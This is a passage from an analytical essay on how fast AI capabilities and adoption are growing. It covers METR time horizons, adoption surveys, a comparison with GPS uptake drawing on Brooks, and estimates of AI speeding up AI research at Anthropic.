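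WeirdML is a partial exception, because it also consists of programming problems but progress on it did not speed up. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for these conditions, which may explain the lack of acceleration. The record also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect.

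Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

### Whether the scale created the acceleration

The acceleration in time horizons could in principle be a product of METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in ability could produce a large rise in the time horizon within that range. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this range in 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the top by February 2025.

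It is fairer to compare growth before and after the easy stretch. The horizon doubled about every 7.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, almost entirely before that stretch, and about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, entirely after it. Difficulty rises fairly evenly outside the easy stretch, so the scale cannot explain the whole acceleration. However, this comparison uses only four models, and METR measured GPT-2 with the older tasks.

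Nguyen and Fithian also showed that a curve that allows for the easy stretch predicts successes and failures better, including on tasks they left out when fitting it. They recommend publishing the full relationship between task length and success alongside each time horizon, especially as researchers add longer tasks.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could also distort the trend. METR counts only successful attempts and treats the resulting task lengths as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because people who fail would probably have needed longer than those who succeed. A systematic error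 as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Such errors don't affect the trend, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up without changing its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, this shifts the date of any milestone by just over four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, an average professional would need longer than the recorded times for those tasks. METR's estimates of the newest models' horizons would then be too low, and growth would be faster than it reported.

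### Judgement and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, but much real work has neither. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. It expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. In a study of other fields, it found similar exponential trends in time horizons, but at very different levels.

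Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the record on such tasks is still too short to show the shape of the trend.

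Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the ECI, which Epoch AI compiles. The organisation's work is mostly research and writing about AI, so the result is weak evidence about other jobs, but it shows that a top ECI score does not guarantee adequate work.

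In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a broader criticism, comparing forecasts based on METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He used an estimate that converts the best ECI score into a METR-style time horizon. For 1 September 2026, it gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models in both settings, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

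OpenAI's data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on its own researchers' use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of assignments that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
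| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Putting these rates into METR's formula gives a rough time horizon for real work at OpenAI. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are much less certain because they require extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table. But they are close to Naam's 12 minutes and fit Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts implied.

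The choice between 50% and 80% therefore matters more here than any other detail. Someone who wants to know whether AI is getting better at long assignments would see rapid progress in OpenAI's data, while a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it would see very little.

Naam discusses several replies from critics, including that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. A direct check supports this. METR's own best figure is 27 hours, but at 50% success rather than 80%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as in the worked example above, it is about 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times.

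Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot check this. But the lead would have to be very large to explain the rest of the gap. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 27-fold difference represents about 17 months of progress.

Critics also point out that some real assignments may be impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the researcher's idea cannot work. If a tenth of assignments are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect model would reach exactly 80%. The 80% horizon could then stay short for years while models improved greatly. This is the most persuasive of the replies, although it does not make the agents more reliable for their users.

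The assignments may also have changed between March and October. Researchers tend to give better agents harder work, even when the expected human time is the same. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model, so a shift towards harder types of work would hide some of the improvement.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about the shape of progress, because the internal records cover only a few months. If real horizons were always a thirtieth of METR's, they would have the same doubling time and reach any given level about 18 months later. They would be growing more slowly than METR's only if that fraction kept shrinking.

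### Computing power, money and prices

Some of AI's progress comes from using more resources rather than using them more efficiently. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In METR's original trend, time horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year, so until 2024 they grew no faster than the computing power used to train the models.

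Since then, time horizons have grown about tenfold a year, while spending has grown more slowly. Williams (2026) reports in *19 charts that explain the state of AI* that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. These totals include equipment unrelated to AI and data centres not yet running, so they are only a rough guide to the computing power available to developers. But a 2.2-fold rise in spending is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in time horizons by itself.

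Developers can also shift computing power between uses. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its other work. Once the share reaches 50%, the amount can at most double unless the company's total computing power grows. Part of the recent acceleration may come from such a shift. If so, that part will fade unless developers find another little-used method to shift computing power to.

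The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. Solar modules, by comparison, took about 11 years to become eight times cheaper.

Epoch AI's best-known example is more extreme than its average. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later. The price fell 750-fold, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate of 13-fold a year. Developers can train small, cheap models to do well on a familiar kind of test, so the price of a given score may fall faster than the price of useful work. These figures also track the price of performance that earlier models had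 already reached, so they do not show that the newest models are cheap to build or run.

### Which shape fits which measure

METR fits an exponential to time horizons rather than a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The logistic fit of February 2026 supports that choice because its ceiling was already too low when the fit appeared.

Growth has been about twice as fast since 2024, so a single exponential does not fit the whole period from 2019 to 2026 well either. There could be two exponentials, with the speed changing when reasoning models arrived, or growth could be superexponential and keep getting faster. If the speed changed only once, growth should continue at roughly the new rate until something limits it. METR's 2026 doubling times slightly favour a single change, since the November figure was no shorter than January's figure for models since 2024, but this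 is weak evidence because the tasks changed.

| Measure | Shape so far | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a single test | S-curve | The maximum score forces it to flatten |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Exponential, about twice as fast since 2024 | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers |
| ECI | Straight line, steeper for reasoning models | Points have no fixed meaning outside the index |
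| WeirdML index | Straight line with no acceleration | Short record before reasoning models |
| Success on OpenAI's internal work | Rising, shape unknown | Only seven months of data |
| Judgement tasks | Improving, shape unknown | No long record |
| Price of a given test score | Exponential fall | Tests may be easier to make cheap than real work |

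## How quickly AI is being taken up

Uptake has to be measured separately from capability, because an AI model's time horizon can double without the model gaining any users. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, every week. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year. Far fewer use it daily, and most companies in a large international survey report that AI has had no effect on their profits.

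### Consumers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has since announced weekly user numbers often enough to show how growth has changed. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as putting the number at 700 million, up from 500 million in March and four times the previous year's. The later figures in the table come from eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), and ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

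| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Average number added per month since the previous row (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 175 | – |
| March 2025 | 500 | 40 |
| August 2025 | 700 | 50 |
| February 2026 | 900 | 30 |
| July 2026 | 1,000 | 20 |
| November 2026 | 1,200 | 50 |

By mid-2026, growth in OpenAI's user numbers seemed to have passed its inflection point. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) called the delay the first real sign that OpenAI was falling short of its own forecasts. Growth then picked up again, with a gain of 200 million users in two months, according to ClawBeat.

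Google's Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, but that count includes anyone who opened the app once during the month. As 林 points out, weekly counts are a better guide to people's habits. Many people also use both products, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

Polls of Americans also differ. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found in April that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. SSRS (2026), another polling company, reported that weekly use of chatbots rose from 52% to 65% in three months.

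### How the question changes the answer

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a latest figure of 25.0%. Other surveys produce figures more than three times as high, partly because they count different things.

The rate of AI adoption depends on whether one counts businesses that use AI, the people they employ, or the people who use it themselves. Suppose nine businesses have 10 employees each, a tenth has 110, and only the largest uses AI. Then 10% of businesses use AI, but 55% of employees work for one that does. If half of its staff use AI themselves, 27.5% of all employees are users. In real economies, larger firms also tend to use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the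 start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Weighting does not explain the whole difference. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of senior executives that put the employment-weighted figure at 78%. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial uses of AI, and that executives may feel pressure to report using it.

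*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with figures from Ramp and McKinsey. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, counts the customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. This count misses free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody uses. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveys managers around the world, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The table adds two figures for employees from *Artificial Intelligence*, a page where Gallup tracks its poll results.

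| Source | What it counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp | US customers that paid for AI in September 2026 | 56% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |

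Small changes in survey wording can look like changes in behaviour. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Census figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes another change in October 2026, when an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new question defines the term as what was formerly called AI, so the effect may be small, but the 25% figure was published after the change.

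### Trying AI and relying on it

Gallup has asked employees about AI since 2023. The table combines its current figures with earlier ones from Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Date | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
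|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Mid-2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Up to mid-2025, occasional use rose 19 percentage points and frequent use only 8. An employee can become an occasional user by asking a chatbot one question, but daily use requires a recurring task that AI does well, and often access to company files and a manager's approval. Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. Counting everyone who has *ever* used AI exaggerates the difference further, because it includes people who tried it once and gave up.

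More recently, intensive use has been catching up with occasional use. In the year to August 2026, occasional use grew by 18%, frequent use by 39% and daily use by 60%. Daily users mostly start as occasional ones, so their numbers can keep rising quickly after first-time users begin to run out.

Even regular users may not use AI much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes uptake as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

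### Profits, jobs and software

According to Benaich, 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made some positive contribution to operating profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that this share has barely changed in a year, although eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. The question doesn't distinguish a company that gained 1% from one that gained 20%, so a flat share could hide growing benefits. The answers are also managers' opinions of what AI caused.

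Two studies of programmers show how a large gain in one activity can shrink before it reaches customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. However, this doubling was in proposed changes rather than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

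Suppose writing code accounts for 36% of the work in a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If planning, testing and review take as long as before, the release takes 77% as long, and output rises by 30%. Even instant coding would raise output by only 56%. Further gains would require faster testing and review, and AI may help with those too.

Effects on employment are also small so far. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey of winter 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest were almost evenly divided between increases and cuts. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

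Lichtenberg cites Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count leaves out jobs that employers don't fill, and it includes any layoffs for which AI was just an excuse. Spending on AI has had a larger measurable effect than using it. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP.

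### Unusually fast or perfectly normal

Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of US households, and later technologies spread faster. Extending that trend to 2022, Epoch AI calculated that a new technology should take about 8 years to reach 10% of its potential users and 10.5 years to reach 30%. It estimated that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months later.

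Better infrastructure probably explains part of the trend. Electricity companies had to wire each house, whereas ChatGPT's first users already had phones and internet connections, and OpenAI could rent computing power from cloud companies. Trying a free website is also a much smaller commitment than buying an appliance, so comparing their adoption rates can mislead. The pollster Verasight's finding that AI had spread about twice as fast as television has this problem, because it counted anyone who used AI at least once a month. The evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology when measured by how many people use it, but not by how many depend on it as they depend on electricity.

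The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that organisations have to change how they work before they get most of the benefit from AI, just as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to make good use of electric motors. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI and its effect on society. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, for example in law or company procedures, so a model cannot remove them by improving itself.

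The historian Lee Vinsel makes a similar argument in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). He calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". Early users show others what is possible, most people wait until the benefits are obvious, and hype encourages people to try AI but cannot make them keep using it if it doesn't help them. Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid corn in much the same way. But Vinsel doesn't measure how fast people are adopting AI, and adoption could follow this pattern and still be unusually fast.

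Evidence from inside firms supports the view that reorganisation is slow. The Census working paper found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks rather than to replace workers. In Gallup's data, only 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

Businesses' own forecasts, however, suggest that whatever is slowing their use of AI is now holding them back less than they expected. In late 2023, they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government study described by TechInformed. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier, according to Lichtenberg.

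The two views conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI measured how many people had started using AI, but left open whether the pace would last, partly because companies may need to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor call their claim very weak, since many readers already accept it without realising it. The claim would be easier to test if they said how many years the reorganisation should take.

### AI and GPS on like terms

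In November 2026 ChatGPT had about one weekly user for every seven people in the world. GPS probably reached one device for every seven people in about 2010, judging from shipments. How their speeds of uptake compare depends almost entirely on when each technology became a usable civilian product.

| Technology | Starting point | Approximate years to one in seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Civilian service declared operational, 1993 | 17 |
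| GPS | End of Selective Availability, 2000 | 10 |
| GPS | Apple's App Store, 2008 | 2 |
| AI | GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, 2020 | 6 |
| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 |

The fairest comparison starts GPS in 2000, when civilians first got the full-accuracy signal, and AI in 2022, when ChatGPT opened to the public. On that basis, AI spread about two and a half times as fast as GPS. If GPS is instead counted from 2008, because phones made it as convenient as ChatGPT, then GPS spread faster.

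The data do not allow a closer comparison of GPS and AI. GPS figures count devices, including phones whose owners never navigate with them, while ChatGPT figures count people who used it in a given week. There is no GPS equivalent of Gallup's question about daily use at work, or of the Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

### Whether uptake has passed its steepest point

Most of the uptake data do not yet show an inflection point. ChatGPT's uptake appeared to slow in early 2026, but the slowdown proved temporary. A chart from September 2025 that Willison discusses showed AI use among large US companies slipping from about 14% to 12%. The Census Bureau changed its question two months later, so nobody can check whether the dip would have continued. Under the new wording, use among large companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40% in October.

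Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts AI use among all US businesses at 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The ratio of users to non-users therefore rose from 0.21 to 0.33, or about 65% a year. These figures are consistent with adoption eventually reaching either all businesses or only half of them. If all businesses eventually adopt AI and the ratio keeps growing at the same rate, adoption will rise fastest when it reaches 50%, around the end of 2028. If only half ever do, it will rise fastest at 25%, which is about the current level.

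Personal use is further along. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of working-age Americans who use AI outside work rose from 45.9% in spring 2025 to 54.8% a year later. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is steepest at 50%, but the year's largest quarterly gain, 3.5 points, came in the last quarter, when the share was already above 50%.

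Occasional use of AI at work is the measure most likely to have passed its inflection point. Gallup's figure rose by five percentage points in the six months to February 2026 and by three in the next six months. Each survey covers more than 20,000 employees, but sampling error could account for nearly a point of each change. Daily use rose by three points in each period.

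## Whether the GPS case supports or undercuts forecasts of rapid AI progress

AI has probably reached individuals faster than GPS did, but companies have been slower to rebuild their work around it. GPS is a useful precedent for that slower process, but a much weaker guide to how fast AI itself will improve, which is the subject of most forecasts of rapid progress.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks started from Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, who co-founded the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The law is that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In the MIT Technology Review essay, Brooks presented GPS as an example of both errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

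1. GPS began with one purpose, delivering bombs accurately. It was hard to get working, and the military accepted it slowly.
2. It then became far more useful than its designers had imagined. By 2017 it helped to keep the US power grid synchronised, determined which seeds farmers planted in each part of a field, and tracked people on parole.
3. Computing, genome sequencing, solar power and several other technologies also disappointed people before exceeding their expectations.
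4. People overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s, and were doing so again in 2017.
5. Near-term forecasts for AI are therefore too high, although long-term ones are probably too low.

Brooks was mostly right about GPS, but the list of other technologies is weak support because it includes only those that recovered from a disappointing start. It leaves out technologies that succeeded without early disappointment, as well as failures such as Hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers through tubes at high speed. All the companies formed to build Hyperloop have now closed, according to *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026).

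Forecasts for GPS itself only partly fit Amara's law. The White House expected civilian service to start five years earlier than it did, but soon after the service began, the market grew faster than anyone had predicted.

GPS was only part of Brooks's case. In the 2017 essay, he addressed how long the long term is by describing six more mistakes that forecasters make, including the "exponentialism" of the iPod example. The last is to assume that new technology spreads as fast as a software update. Factories still run on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one major manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

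### Four time scales

The August 2026 essay separates four processes that Brooks thinks people confuse.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks took about 60 years to lead to today's language models |
| Generating hype | As little as a year | AI agents went from nothing in mid-2025 to dominating the AI advertisements on San Francisco's buses |
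| Deploying a product at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, an operating system begun in 1991, was not adopted by Microsoft until 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Household electricity, air travel and container shipping |

This is a better argument than the one from GPS, because it allows performance and uptake to grow at different rates. Brooks accepts that major improvements can arrive about every six months once an idea works in the laboratory. Someone could therefore agree with all four estimates and still expect AI's time horizons to keep doubling.

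The deployment figure fits GPS well, since it took about 19 years from the start of civilian service in 1993 for 2 billion devices to be in use. ChatGPT spread much faster than the figure suggests, reaching a billion weekly users in under four years. But Brooks is thinking mainly of businesses that have to rebuild their work around new software, and few have done that with AI.

The 50-year figure looks too high for at least one of Brooks's examples. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and by the 1980s containers had transformed trade between rich countries.

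### When the long run begins

The history of GPS also supports the opposite lesson, that a slow start is poor evidence that a technology's effects will stay small. In 1985 the constellation was incomplete, the programme had recently lost and regained its funding, and surveyors were almost the only commercial customers. None of this suggested that billions of people would one day carry receivers. The small effect of AI on most companies' profits in 2026 is likewise poor evidence of a low limit on what AI will eventually do.

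Amara's law doesn't specify when the short run ends, so it can't settle which lesson applies. The table shows AI's age measured from four possible starting points, and what was happening to GPS at the same age, measured from its first satellite in 1978.

| Start of AI's development | Age in 2026 | GPS at the same age |
|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth workshop that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", 1956 | 70 years | GPS is only 48 years old |
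| Deep learning's success with images, 2012 | 14 years | 1992, just after the Gulf War |
| The design behind today's language models, 2017 | 9 years | 1987, waiting for the shuttle to fly again |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 1982, the last year of the funding crisis |

Amara's law implies that people now underestimate AI if its start is dated from 1956, which puts it well into the long run, but that they probably overestimate it if its start is dated from 2022.

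Amara's law follows if people forecast linear growth while a technology's real effect grows exponentially. Suppose they expect the effect to grow by 10 units a year, but it starts at 1 and doubles every year. After three years, the forecast is 30 and the real effect is 8. The real effect overtakes the forecast after nearly six years, and by year ten it is 1,024 instead of 100. If the effect doubles every two years, it takes about 14 years to overtake the forecast. The long run therefore starts sooner when growth is faster, so using Amara's law to estimate when the long run will start for AI requires first establishing how fast AI's effect is growing.

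### What GPS and AI have in common

Brooks's evidence about GPS concerns its uptake and effect, while forecasts of rapid AI progress mostly concern performance. These followed different paths in GPS, so sales were a poor guide to accuracy. Civilian accuracy improved about fivefold overnight in 2000, and the error of good receivers had stopped falling by about 2011, when the number of devices was still growing quickly.

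The plateau in accuracy is not a good guide to AI either. Most drivers gain little once a position is accurate to five metres. Some uses of AI, such as transcribing clear speech, have a similar limit, but a company would pay more for a system that can do a month's work unaided than for one that can do a day's.

Another difference is that GPS could not give continuous positions until its satellite constellation was nearly complete, while ChatGPT worked on devices that people already owned. AI does need data centres, which take years to build, but a developer can offer a new model to every customer on the day it is ready.

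Robots are much more like GPS. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Thirty-nine years later, Waymo leads the American market for driverless taxis and has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. Some hardware spreads faster, though. The growth in Falcon 9 launches surprised Brooks. SpaceX had launched the rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, with the total rising by more than a third a year.

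GPS and AI have also been funded differently. No branch of the American military wanted to pay for GPS, and because the signal was free, extra users brought the programme no revenue. Several companies compete in AI, so if one cut its spending, the others could continue. They also sell what they build, and by July 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In this respect AI is closer to the chip industry, whose growing sales paid for better chips. However, AI companies depend on many of the same investors, who could lose confidence in all of them at once.

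### AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers now use their models to help build the next ones, and METR has tried to measure how much difference this makes at Anthropic. GPS was not used to design its successor, and the closest parallel was in the 1980s, when sales to surveyors paid for research on better receivers.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that other factors had probably contributed in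 late 2025.

Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The 1.9 figure could also be too high because Anthropic had tuned its models to the tests, or because its earlier progress was unusually slow. However, Mowshowitz points out that a single jump followed by the old rate of progress could fit the public models alone but not the unreleased ones.

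The evidence about the cause is weaker. METR found no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

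Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to improve AI methods to double the pace of progress. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If better methods normally account for half of all progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total while computing power grows as before. If they account for two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

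Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, which gives:

speed of finding new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Making this two to three times as fast without extra computing power for experiments requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then accounts for each new method being harder to find than the last, and arrives at roughly ten times as much.

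This is close to the highest estimates from Anthropic's staff, who put the gain at up to 12-fold in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight. The result also depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered less, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same two- to threefold speed-up would require 10 to 39 times as much labour. Figures that high would raise doubts about whether AI had caused most of the acceleration.

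Faster research does not necessarily keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback between AI and AI research into three stages: better AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A weak stage can stop the process from compounding. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents any large gain, but the shortage could still become a problem later.

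Less than six weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version, each improvement leads to a further one that is r times as large, so the total improvement is 1/(1 - r) times the original. Naam's estimate corresponds to r between 0.1 and 0.2.

| Strength of feedback, r | Total improvement from an initial gain of 100 |
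|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 500 |
| 1 or more | No limit until something else intervenes |

METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with the lower end of this table if AI caused most of the acceleration. But a technology can help improve itself for decades without speeding up progress. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet the industry still needed more and more researchers to keep up its usual pace.

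In a September 2026 note, Narayanan objected that AI can automate research tasks without making research much faster. At many software companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet these companies release products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to remain responsible for the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and fears that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas. METR's finding is evidence against this for problems with clear answers, but it doesn't settle the matter for research whose value becomes clear only years later.

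The report changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

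A result that surprising could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR would report such an acceleration 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A reader who initially gave the acceleration a 4% probability should then raise it to only 27%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, and METR's team saw data that outside readers cannot assess. But a single redacted study of one company is weak support for a confident date.

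### How well analogies predict

People who forecast with a single analogy usually choose it after they have made up their minds. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a more disciplined method on eight real conflicts, including a takeover battle, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water. They disguised most of the conflicts and asked experts to choose the outcome from a short list.

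Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted the outcome each case suggested. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

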